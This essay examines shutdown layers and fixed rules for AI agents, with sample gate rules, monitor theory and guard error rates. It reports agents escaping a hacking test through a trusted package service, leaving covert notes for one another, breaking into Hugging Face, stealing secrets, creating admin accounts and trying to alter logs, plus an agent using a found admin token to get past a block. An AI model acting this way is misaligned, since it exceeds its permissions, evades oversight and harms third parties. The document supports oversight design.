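The rules below are for the maintenance agent. In a busy hour it normally spends about $40, sends about 100 requests a minute and runs two copies of itself. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real company would base them on its own agent's records.

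```
APPROVED_HOSTS = code store, package library, test servers, release server
ISSUED_KEYS    = the four credentials issued to this agent

Before each action:
  R1  if the destination is not in APPROVED_HOSTS:
          refuse the action
          if this is the third such refusal in 10 minutes: PAUSE
  R2  if the credential is not in ISSUED_KEYS:
          refuse the action, then CUT OFF
  R3  if the action would change the gate, these rules or the log:
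          refuse the action, then CUT OFF

Every 10 seconds:
  R4  if spending > $200 in the last hour
          or > $1,000 in the last 24 hours:               PAUSE
  R5  if requests > 600 in the last minute:               PAUSE
  R6  if running copies > 5:                              CUT OFF
  R7  if the gate's fingerprint is not the approved one:  CUT OFF
  R8  if the last approval signal is over 15 minutes old: PAUSE

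PAUSE:
  hold all new actions, keep the agent's memory, alert the owner
  if nobody responds within 20 minutes: CUT OFF

CUT OFF:
  revoke ISSUED_KEYS and any other credential the agent has tried
  close open sessions
  block the agent's network
  save its memory and the log
  stop every copy
  stay off until a person resets the layer

If the gate fails, no action passes.
```

Suppose the agent needs software that is not in the package library and tries to download it from an unknown website. The gate blocks the download. If the agent tries twice more within ten minutes, R1 pauses it and alerts the owner. If the agent instead finds an engineer's password in an old file and tries to use it, R2 cuts the agent off at the first attempt. The layer also revokes the password, because a copy of the agent elsewhere might have it too.

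R4 needs both limits. With only the hourly limit, an agent could spend $199 every hour, or nearly $4,800 a day, without triggering the rule.

For R8, a second computer sends an approval signal every five minutes unless someone at the company has withdrawn approval. The rule trips after about three missed signals in a row. If the network loses one signal in a hundred, and each loss is independent, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. At 288 signals a day, that would cause a false pause about once in nine and a half years. But a network failure usually blocks more than one signal in a row, so false pauses would be more frequent than that.

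The second computer also runs R7, because a gate that someone has altered may no longer check itself correctly. This computer needs its own power to revoke the agent's credentials and block the agent's network access. Otherwise it could detect the tampering but would have to rely on the altered gate to act.

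## Can a fixed rule tell a dangerous action from ordinary work?

A fixed rule can detect that an agent has contacted an unlisted computer or used a password that nobody gave it. It often cannot detect harm, because the same command can be maintenance in one context and sabotage in another. This is less of a problem at sea, where speed and course are nearly enough to identify a threat.

In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a guard on the company's coding agent, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The same command would have been correct if the user had meant the shared branches.

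### When harm and work look alike

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, separates dangers that show in the text of a command from dangers that depend on its purpose. A command that erases a whole disk is easy to recognise as dangerous. A command that fetches a stored password is harder to judge, because an engineer may run it to find a fault and a thief may run it to steal. Any rule that blocks this command to prevent theft also blocks the engineer's work.

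Yang wrote an extra set of rules for cloud systems and tested it on new examples to see whether more rules would help. Overall accuracy rose from 48 to 56 percent, but it did not change in three categories where purpose matters most, including threats to databases, where it stayed at 29 percent. Language models acting as judges scored about 84 percent on the same examples. Most of the examples were attacks that depend on purpose, so the rules would probably do better on everyday traffic.

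Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each allowed. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed 483 recorded attacks of this type against five fixed rules. One rule forbade deletion without earlier approval. In one attack, the agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm for deletion" and then deleted the entry. The rule did not trigger because the agent's own call met the approval requirement.

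### What a monitor can enforce

Better rules can fix some of these failures but not all of them. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved a limit on every mechanism that only watches a program run and halts it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy must therefore meet three conditions before a monitor can enforce it:

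1. The policy judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can make it acceptable.
3. Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the policy, there is some number of steps i for which

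every run that begins with the first i steps of σ also breaks the policy

Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read the file. If it has, the monitor halts the program when it tries to send a message.

Three policies for the maintenance agent show where the limit falls.

**"Never contact an unlisted host."** A monitor can enforce this rule because breaking it requires an attempt to connect, which the monitor can refuse. But the monitor must cover every way of making a connection, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Even looking up a web address sends a few characters to another computer, and an agent could hide part of a password in them.

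The policy **"Leak no secret by any pattern of behaviour"** fails the first condition, so no monitor of this type can enforce it exactly. Suppose the agent has read that the company is about to be sold, and an outsider can see when the agent downloads software. The agent could download at nine o'clock if the sale is going ahead and at ten if it is not. The gate would record one permitted download at nine. Whether that download leaked the secret depends on what the agent would have done if there were no sale, which the record of a single run does not contain.

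A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as allowing no connections after the agent has read a confidential file. This would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from downloading software for a good reason after reading the file. Schneider points out that the most extreme policy allows no runs at all.

**"Intend no harm."** The record of actions does not contain intentions. Two agents may run the same command to delete a table, one to free up space and the other to destroy evidence. A rule that depends only on the actions must treat both agents alike.

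A monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property if it cannot control the events that violate that property. For example, "no customer waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing, and halting the agent would only make the customer wait longer.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A gate can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. It cannot exactly enforce the rule "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list". The gate can check the recipient, but deciding whether a message contains personal data takes a judge that may be wrong.

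Ray also gives a reason to keep the rules simple. A program can always work out whether a set of simple spending limits and revocations will ever trigger, but no program can do this for every set of rules in a language with two counters that can go down as well as up.

### What a monitor gains by editing actions

Schneider's monitor can only allow a step or halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress steps and insert new ones. Such a monitor can hold back a step, report it to the program as successful, and carry it out later if the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

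An editing monitor can therefore enforce "any agent that changes records must eventually log an audit" by holding back the changes until the agent logs the audit. An agent breaches this policy when it changes records, but a later audit repairs the breach, so the policy fails Schneider's second condition. Ligatti and colleagues proved that editing monitors can enforce a broad class of such policies, in which an endless run is acceptable if it keeps returning to an acceptable state. These monitors cannot enforce "close every file you open" if the agent uses several files, because at least one file may be open at every moment.

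For the maintenance agent, the gate could apply a series of database changes to a copy and update the real database only if the copy passes tests. That would catch some harm that checking each change separately would miss.

But the gate cannot delay every action. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Ray proves that a gate that must immediately allow or block each irreversible action is strictly weaker than an editing monitor. For example, an editing monitor can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by delaying the payment until the confirmation comes, but such a gate cannot, because it must allow or block the payment before then.

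### Giving the rule better facts

Editing gives the monitor more power but no more information, which it often lacks. A refund may be legitimate while a manager's permission is in force but forbidden after the manager withdraws it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. Each scenario has two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a rule based only on the operation gets half the versions wrong.

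If the permission is in a structured record, a fixed rule can look it up. Jing and colleagues also collected 1,594 requests from public examples for two policy engines, which are programs that decide access by fixed rules. They tested language models on 1,215 of these requests and used the engines' decisions as the correct answers, so this was not an independent test of the engines. Qwen3.5-27B matched the engines 99.1 percent of the time, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of 448 forbidden requests. The results suggest that a company doesn't need to ask a language model when it has already written the permission down in a form that a program can check.

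In the recordings that Kekatos and colleagues used, approvals were rare, so a rule against unapproved deletions became in practice a rule against deletions. The record must also be trustworthy. After an attacker planted a single line in the text, a simple check on where a payee's details came from missed 94 to 99 percent of the cases it would otherwise have flagged. Checking the lookup that produced the details solved the problem.

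### The sample rules on six tasks

Here is how the rules for the maintenance agent would handle three ordinary tasks and three harmful ones:

| Task | What the layer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: correct a spelling mistake on the website and release the new version | Nothing | Correct |
| Ordinary: send 2,000 requests a minute to a test server to prepare for holiday traffic | R5 pauses the agent | False stop |
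| Ordinary: use a temporary password that an engineer supplied but forgot to add to the list | R2 cuts the agent off and revokes the password | False stop |
| Harmful: send customer records to an unknown computer | R1 refuses the connection | Correct |
| Harmful: copy private code to a public page on the approved code store | Nothing | Missed stop |
| Harmful: in three releases, turn off backups, delete the old ones and erase customer data | Nothing | Missed stop |

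These tasks are illustrations, so the score of two out of six does not measure how often such rules fail. It is more useful to ask whether the company could repair each failure.

The company could easily allow the traffic test by exempting the test servers from R5, but then an agent stuck in a loop on those servers would go unnoticed. The temporary password needs better record-keeping rather than a different rule. The public code page is the most encouraging case, because the company could approve particular private pages instead of the whole code store, and the gate could then detect the difference between sharing and leaking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar change to its guard, which now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

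The three releases are the hardest to deal with. A ban on deleting backups would stop the second release, but it would also stop the agent from deleting old backups when the disk is full. Only someone who considers all three releases together and knows why the agent made them can be confident that they are harmful.

### Measured error rates

Several studies from 2026 measured how often rule-based guards make mistakes, and some compared them with learned classifiers:

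| Guard | Dangers missed | Ordinary work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 13.9% | 77.8% |
| 23 rules about behaviour | 75.9% | 25.0% |
| A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) on the same test | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Five general rules | 29.9% | 29.3% |
| The same five rules, banking tasks only | 2.6% | 79.2% |
| Yang's rules on familiar types of action | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Anthropic's learned classifier | 17% | 0.4% |

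The rows are not directly comparable. Some studies count whole runs, others count single actions, and each used its own examples.

The first three rows come from *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), which tested guards on 108 harmful runs by coding agents and 108 matching harmless ones. Language models generated the runs, based on patterns from real incidents. The 847 patterns flagged 86 percent of the harmful runs, but on average five steps before anything harmful happened. Only 23 percent of these detections came at the harmful step or in the three steps after it. The patterns mostly matched ordinary code that happened to come before the harm, which is why they also flagged so many harmless runs.

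Kekatos and colleagues tested their five general rules on recordings of an assistant under attack. In banking, the rules caught nearly every attack because the attacks moved money, but they also flagged most legitimate tasks, which moved money too. In travel, they flagged only 11.1 percent of ordinary tasks but missed 83.5 percent of attacks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this imprecise are better for choosing cases for human review than for blocking actions.

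Yang's result is the best for fixed rules, but their accuracy fell from 95 percent on the familiar types of action to 48 percent on the new examples. The paper on an earlier version of the system, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), reports a test that added a language model as a second judge. Misses fell from 5.4 to 0.8 percent, but false alarms rose from 2.3 to 9.0 percent because the model was cautious when it lacked information about the company's policies.

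Anthropic's classifier is a language model that checks the agent's riskier actions. Its false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and its miss rate from only 52 real cases in which an agent went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Learned guards therefore also have difficulty telling dangerous actions from ordinary work, though less than fixed rules do.

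People are not necessarily better at recognizing dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the agent's routine requests for approval. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

These results favour using a learned classifier to judge what actions mean, but only as one of the outer defences. It may share the other outer defences' blind spots, and the last layer should do something simpler than judge meaning.

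### Rare dangers among many actions

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false stops, because real dangers are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million actions a day, with one dangerous action every 100 days. Suppose also that the shutdown layer catches every dangerous action and wrongly stops only one harmless action in a million, which is far better than any guard in the table. Over 100 days, it would make about 1,000 false stops and one correct one.

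Ten million actions at one in a million give 10 false stops a day, or 1,000 in 100 days. In the same period there is one justified stop. The general formula is

share of stops that are justified = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the chance that an action is dangerous, d is the chance that the rule catches a dangerous action, and f is the chance that it stops a harmless one. Here p is one in a billion, d is 1 and f is one in a million, which gives about one in a thousand. Since d is already at its maximum, a better detector of danger cannot improve the result. For half the stops to be justified, f would have to fall to about one in a billion.

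Felicia and colleagues did the same calculation for their own guards, assuming that 8.1 percent of runs were harmful. About 9 percent of the alarms from the 847 patterns would be real, compared with 60 percent of the language model's. If only one run in a million were harmful, about one in 59,000 of the language model's alarms would be real. A captain partly avoids this problem by arming Phalanx only when an attack is likely, but an agent's shutdown layer has to work on ordinary days too.

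The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless actions that Anthropic's classifier checks, and each has an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm. If every alarm ended the session, about 55 percent of such sessions would end early. Anthropic refuses the flagged action and lets the agent try another way. It stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. R1 in the sample rules works similarly, but R2 cuts the agent off at once, so it needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

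A narrower boundary improves the arithmetic by applying the rule to fewer actions. Suppose the layer checks only attempts to use certain credentials, change the guard or reach a few critical systems, which make up 1,000 of the 10 million daily actions. Suppose also that 60 percent of real dangers involve one of these:

| Design | Harmless actions stopped | False stops in 100 days | Real dangers caught in 100 days | Share of stops justified |
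|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Check only the boundary | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Check only the boundary, but ordinary work sometimes crosses it | 1 in a thousand | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

Most stops under the second design are worth investigating, but the design misses 40 percent of dangers, which the outer defences must handle alone. The third design shows that the improvement depends on the rule rarely forbidding legitimate work. If one in a thousand of the checked actions is legitimate work that the rule forbids, nearly all the stops are false again.

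### Can the rule avoid judging danger at all?

Supporters of a narrow boundary can reply that the layer only has to enforce a few limits that legitimate work does not cross, so it does not need to recognise danger. If an agent tries to change its own safeguards, the company wants it to stop, whether it is malicious, confused or under an attacker's control. Phalanx likewise does not need to identify a missile, as long as friendly aircraft stay away.

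Some experiments support this. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel refused every change to protected parts and allowed the harmless changes. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials in which rules about declared permissions blocked no legitimate requests, but 17 forbidden actions got through because they used a permitted ability in the wrong setting. The simulation had an unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, and the paper predicts some false refusals in real use.

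*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a gate that blocked destructive operations. The gate refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps. In one case, an agent running on a DeepSeek model tried seven times to clear a calendar with a blocked command. It reported trying every credential it had, including an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. A fixed rule can recognise this behaviour without understanding why the agent wanted to clear the calendar. Narrow gates also need not make agents less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a fixed gate could raise the number of tasks agents completed by blocking mistakes that would have made tasks impossible to finish.

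The main objection to fixed rules is that useful agents keep needing exceptions. When a company adopts a new supplier, moves to another code repository or asks the agent to help with payroll, the agent needs connections that were previously forbidden. Anthropic makes the same point about sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other systems. Each new ability needs its own configuration, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a fixed rule gives consistent answers but not necessarily correct ones, and a missing exception can make it wrong.

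Exceptions also tend to become too broad. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. About 5 percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any program written in Python. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

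This is indirect evidence about a shutdown layer, because those users were avoiding frequent approval requests rather than rare stops. They could also change the settings themselves, which a company can prevent. But people would similarly want to avoid a shutdown layer if it often interrupted useful work. Jing and colleagues warn that people frustrated by false refusals may turn a guard off or give the agent wider permissions, much as USS Stark's crew kept Phalanx out of automatic mode.

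The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. R1, which lists approved computers, will need a new entry whenever the company changes suppliers, and every entry gives the agent another place to send data. The spending and request limits in R4 and R5 will need to change as the agent's work grows. R2 needs careful records, but a company can issue new passwords without changing the rule. R3 and R7, which protect the guard itself, should hardly ever need an exception, because no maintenance task requires the agent to alter the program that restrains it. An immediate cutoff is easiest to justify for R2, R3 and R7. Refusing the action or pausing the agent is a better response when it breaks R1, R4 or R5, because ordinary work keeps changing what those rules should allow.

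## Would the layer act in time, and would the danger then be over?

A shutdown layer is useful only if it acts before the serious harm and the harm then ends. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, is a good case for checking both conditions because OpenAI has published a timeline that is often accurate to the minute.

### What happened between May and July 2026

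The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up. They looked for the answers on other computers, including Hugging Face's, where they guessed the solutions might be.

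OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
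| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to investigate, and staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |

About 76 hours passed between the agents regaining internet access and first extracting confidential data from Hugging Face, whereas a missile crosses Phalanx's effective range in less than six seconds. Even a slow shutdown layer would have had time to act, as would a person, but nothing triggered a shutdown after the first violation.

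### Where the boundary would have had to be

A ban on internet traffic from isolated agents defines the violation exactly. OpenAI had such a ban, and on 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. But the agents' traffic reached the internet through a shared service that OpenAI trusted to fetch software packages. OpenAI allowed the agents to contact this service and allowed the service to contact the internet.

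Sample rule R1 has the same gap, because the package library is on its list of approved computers. A gate at the edge of the sandbox would record only a permitted visit to the library. The company would need a second list at the library's own exit, naming the few sites it may download packages from. The first outside page the agents reached on 8 July belonged to a public bug tracker, which is very unlikely to have been on that list. With this second list, the rule would have tripped that day, three days before the break-in, and probably also on 26 May, more than six weeks before it. OpenAI now bars its riskiest workloads from "direct or transitive Internet access", which includes access through another system.

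The agent kept running after the refusal on 9 July and found the other route. R1 might not have stopped it either, because it pauses an agent only after three refusals in ten minutes. In a test of hacking ability, an isolated agent that tries to reach the internet even once is probably worth pausing.

Until early July, many workloads also shared one credential for the service. A rule at the exit could have detected forbidden traffic, but the credential would not have shown which agent was responsible, so the layer would have had to stop every workload that used the service. Giving each agent its own credential makes a false stop much less disruptive, because it halts one agent instead of a whole research department.

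The exit rule would have missed the notes that agents left for one another. They wrote the early ones using credentials OpenAI had issued them, in a service they were allowed to use. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used such a channel between 7 and 13 July. A rule that let agents read from the package library but not write to it might have prevented this, but someone would first have had to foresee that agents could use the library to exchange messages.

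The exit rule is also easier to think of with hindsight, but it works without anyone knowing which flaw the agents have found, because it covers where the traffic goes.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

The OpenAI team that noticed the forbidden internet access in late May also saw messages passing between agents, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not understand what those messages meant. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents and found that they were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff let the run continue.

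Their decision is less strange than it looks. Agents in a hacking test probe computers all day because that is their task, so an alert about probing seems ordinary. Internet traffic from an isolated sandbox is much less ambiguous, because OpenAI had set up the test to run without it. A mandatory stop triggered by that traffic would have worked even if nobody recognised the traffic's importance.

People would still have had to decide when to restart. After the crash, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and at six minutes past midnight on 8 July the agents were on the internet again. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still had unsolved tasks. The main model had also trained partly while the earlier channel was open, so it may have learned to look for another one.

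An automatic stop in May could also have ended in a quick repair and a restart. It would have been more useful if it had lasted until a named person could explain why the agents had gone outside, as well as how. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop an agent now

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that before the incident OpenAI closely monitored only the workloads it considered riskiest. The new system covers far more and relies on learned monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine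 the agent's actions and reasoning.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a stop can take an hour. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Responding within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, although it has had the incident to learn from. But an hour is too slow to stop some individual steps. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data, and any agent that read the board could then use them.

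On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created an administrator account. If the 30-minute limit had applied, staff would have paused the runs by 12:33, before the first of these events at 14:43. This assumes that the alert, which concerned unusual account activity, would have counted as one of the most serious.

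The new monitoring may not have ended such escapes. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written news summary, says OpenAI halted work on its top models on 20 September after another sandboxed model reached the internet.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室*, explains the steps:

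1. A monitor sends Control Room the number of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back. Depending on the risk, monitors can raise an alert or pause a job directly.

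Control Room is closer to a shutdown layer than the paging system OpenAI introduced in August. It sits outside the agent, fails closed, and can act without a person. It also brings OpenAI nearer to its goal of fully autonomous shutdown. The main difference from Phalanx is that a learned monitor's judgement still triggers Control Room. A fixed exit rule could use the same switch. Checking a destination against a list takes almost no compute, so OpenAI could run this rule alongside the learned monitors and let either one stop a job.

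Thirty-five seconds may still be too long for some harms. At its usual 100 requests a minute, the maintenance agent could send about 58 more in that time. A gate that refuses a forbidden action avoids this delay, because the action never takes effect. Response time matters more for dangers that no single action reveals, such as steadily rising spending, and for dangers that someone recognises only after the action has taken effect.

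### What the stop left behind

Stopping the runs on 19 July did not end the incident. Early the next day, responders shut down six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected group of computers from scratch. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version of the model, which had been handling little traffic. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

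Stolen credentials can outlast the agent that stole them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

The sample rules handle this badly because CUT OFF revokes only the agent's own credentials and any others it has tried, and an agent that has read 956 secrets may have tried only a few. The company would have to replace every secret the agent could have read, including those that other programs need for ordinary work.

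*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which halts an incident, from neutralising the threat, which removes its cause. Lifting containment without neutralising the threat brings back the original danger, much as OpenAI's restart on 7 July did. The paper covers catastrophes far larger than this one, but the distinction is just as useful for a single company.

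Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. If trading agents set one another off, for example, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, and the company can reset it quickly because the problem ends when the link breaks. An AI system that works against its operators calls for measures that escalate and remain in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. The July agents don't fit neatly into either group. They were mostly trying to get answers to test questions, but they kept finding new routes when OpenAI closed the old ones. A trigger rule can't be used to distinguish accidents from adversaries, so CUT OFF rightly keeps the agent off until a person resets it.

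### Half-finished work and services that depend on the agent

Suppose the maintenance agent is installing a new version of the company's software on ten servers, and the layer correctly shuts it down after the sixth. The six updated servers store addresses in a format that the other four cannot read, so the shutdown causes customers' orders to fail.

The company could avoid this by having the agent prepare ten spare servers and then move all the customers across in one step. The gate could also require instructions for undoing each change before allowing it. After a cutoff, a simple program would carry out those instructions, starting with the most recent change. The program would need its own credentials, because the layer would have just revoked the agent's. Someone would also have to check the instructions, since a faulty agent may write faulty ones. Neither method can recall an email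 or reliably reverse a bank transfer.

Other services may also have come to rely on the agent without anyone noticing. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on why some systems are hard to switch off, points out that removing a system can damage other valuable things built on top of it. For example, the maintenance agent might restart the payment program whenever it freezes, about twice a week. Payments would continue after a cutoff, then fail a few days later. A company could find many of these dependencies by switching the agent off for a week, with engineers ready to step in.

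### Agents that cannot simply freeze

An agent that edits files can usually wait. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses the internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. The pause does little more than delay the work, because a half-edited file doesn't change in the meantime.

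Demand on a power grid keeps changing after an agent is stopped. Suppose an agent sets the output of an island's generators, and the layer stops it when demand is rising by 1 megawatt a minute. If the generators stay at their last setting, they will be 10 megawatts short after ten minutes, and a large enough shortage will black out the island. The grid needs a backup controller that takes over immediately, such as a simple one that raises output when the grid's frequency falls. It may waste fuel, but it keeps the island supplied with power while engineers investigate.

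The safe state available to a drone can change from one minute to the next. Suppose a delivery drone has six minutes of battery left and is five minutes from its base. A backup autopilot can fly it home if the layer acts within a minute. After that, the backup has to land wherever it can, perhaps on a busy road. The trigger rule must therefore account for battery charge and distance from the base, just as the guard on a car must account for its stopping distance.

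These agents also need a different shutdown procedure. The layer revokes the maintenance agent's credentials first and stops its program last, but with the drone it must start the backup and check that the backup has control before it cuts off anything. A gate failure should also trigger this handover, because the sample rule blocks every action when the gate fails, which would leave the drone with no pilot.

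### Confirming the stop

Phalanx can watch its target break up on radar, and even so USS El Paso's gun went on firing at a drone it had already hit. Confirming that an agent has stopped is harder, because silence at the gate shows only that nothing is using the gate. The company would have to establish four things:

1. **No copy is running.** Staff need a complete list of the jobs that use the model, and must check it against every computer the agent could reach. A central register such as Control Room makes this much easier.
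2. **No stolen credential works.** Staff can test each credential the agent could have read and check that the service refuses it.
3. **Nothing the agent planted remains.** Staff can compare accounts, scheduled jobs and programs with a record from before the run, or rebuild the computers entirely.
4. **No task is half done.** Someone has to complete or reverse each unfinished change.

All of this depends on records the agent could not alter. According to Greenblatt, the July agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders rely on.

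Staff would then have to watch for further activity, and a quiet day proves little. Suppose a leftover program contacts another computer once a week on average, at random times. The chance of seeing nothing for t days is

P(no contact in t days) = e^(−t/7)

That is 87 percent for one day, 37 percent for a week and about 1.4 percent for 30 days. The company would need to watch for a month to be reasonably confident, and even that assumes the program doesn't wait until the company stops watching. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when containment relaxes.

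Good engineering makes shutdown harder. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that engineers avoid single points of failure, so a reliable system keeps running when one part stops. Anyone who wants to shut it down has to find and stop every part.

### An agent that is already somewhere else

A shutdown layer can cut off only what its owner controls. In July, the agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's computers, but the models that wrote them ran at OpenAI. OpenAI could have stopped the agents by stopping the models' output. A program the agents had installed at Hugging Face to collect new commands could have kept running, but no agent would have been sending it any.

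The owner has no such control over an agent that has copied its model to another company's computers, or that uses another company's model with a stolen password. The agent's traffic no longer passes through the owner's gate, and the agent depends on nothing the owner can withhold. The owner can still replace its own credentials and warn others, but only the company hosting the agent or supplying its model can shut it down.

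Those companies first have to find out what they are hosting, and in July that took days even though both sides were investigating. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found.

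## What if the agent adapts to the rule?

Missile designers have adapted to ship defences, and Phalanx's makers have revised the gun in response. Newer missiles fly faster, dive from above or weave as they approach. According to NavWeaps, the 1988 Block 1 model has a radar antenna that searches continuously from the horizon to straight overhead, so it can engage missiles in steeper dives than the original could. Block 1A has a better computer for use against manoeuvring missiles, and Block 1B has longer barrels and heavier rounds. Even so, NavWeaps reports growing doubt that the 20-millimetre gun is effective enough against modern missiles.

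Attackers can also fire several missiles at once. The newest mounts turn at about 115 degrees a second, so swinging from a missile on one side of the ship to one on the opposite side takes about 1.6 seconds. That is about a third of the 4.8 seconds available against a missile flying at 268 metres a second.

If a shutdown layer is fail-closed, a flood of requests delays each action but lets none through unchecked. The people who review the stops are easier to overwhelm. Suppose 100 agents trip the PAUSE rule at once and one engineer needs five minutes to review each case. The engineer can review four before the 20-minute limit runs out, and the layer then cuts off the other 96.

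Missiles and guns improve over years, because their designers have to build new models. A missile does not adapt to the ship's gun in flight. An AI agent can adapt much sooner. If developers train it with the guard running, training can reward any behaviour that gets past the guard. The agent may also work out the rule during a single task from the error messages that follow each refusal.

Some adaptation is welcome. Sample rule R2 forbids the violation itself, so an agent that learns never to use a password nobody issued to it has learned what the rule is meant to enforce. R5 is different because it limits a quantity that often rises when something is wrong. An agent can learn to stay just under that limit, at 590 requests a minute, and still do harm.

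### How stops affect learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then switches it off and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, fetching boxes now earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable the switch instead.

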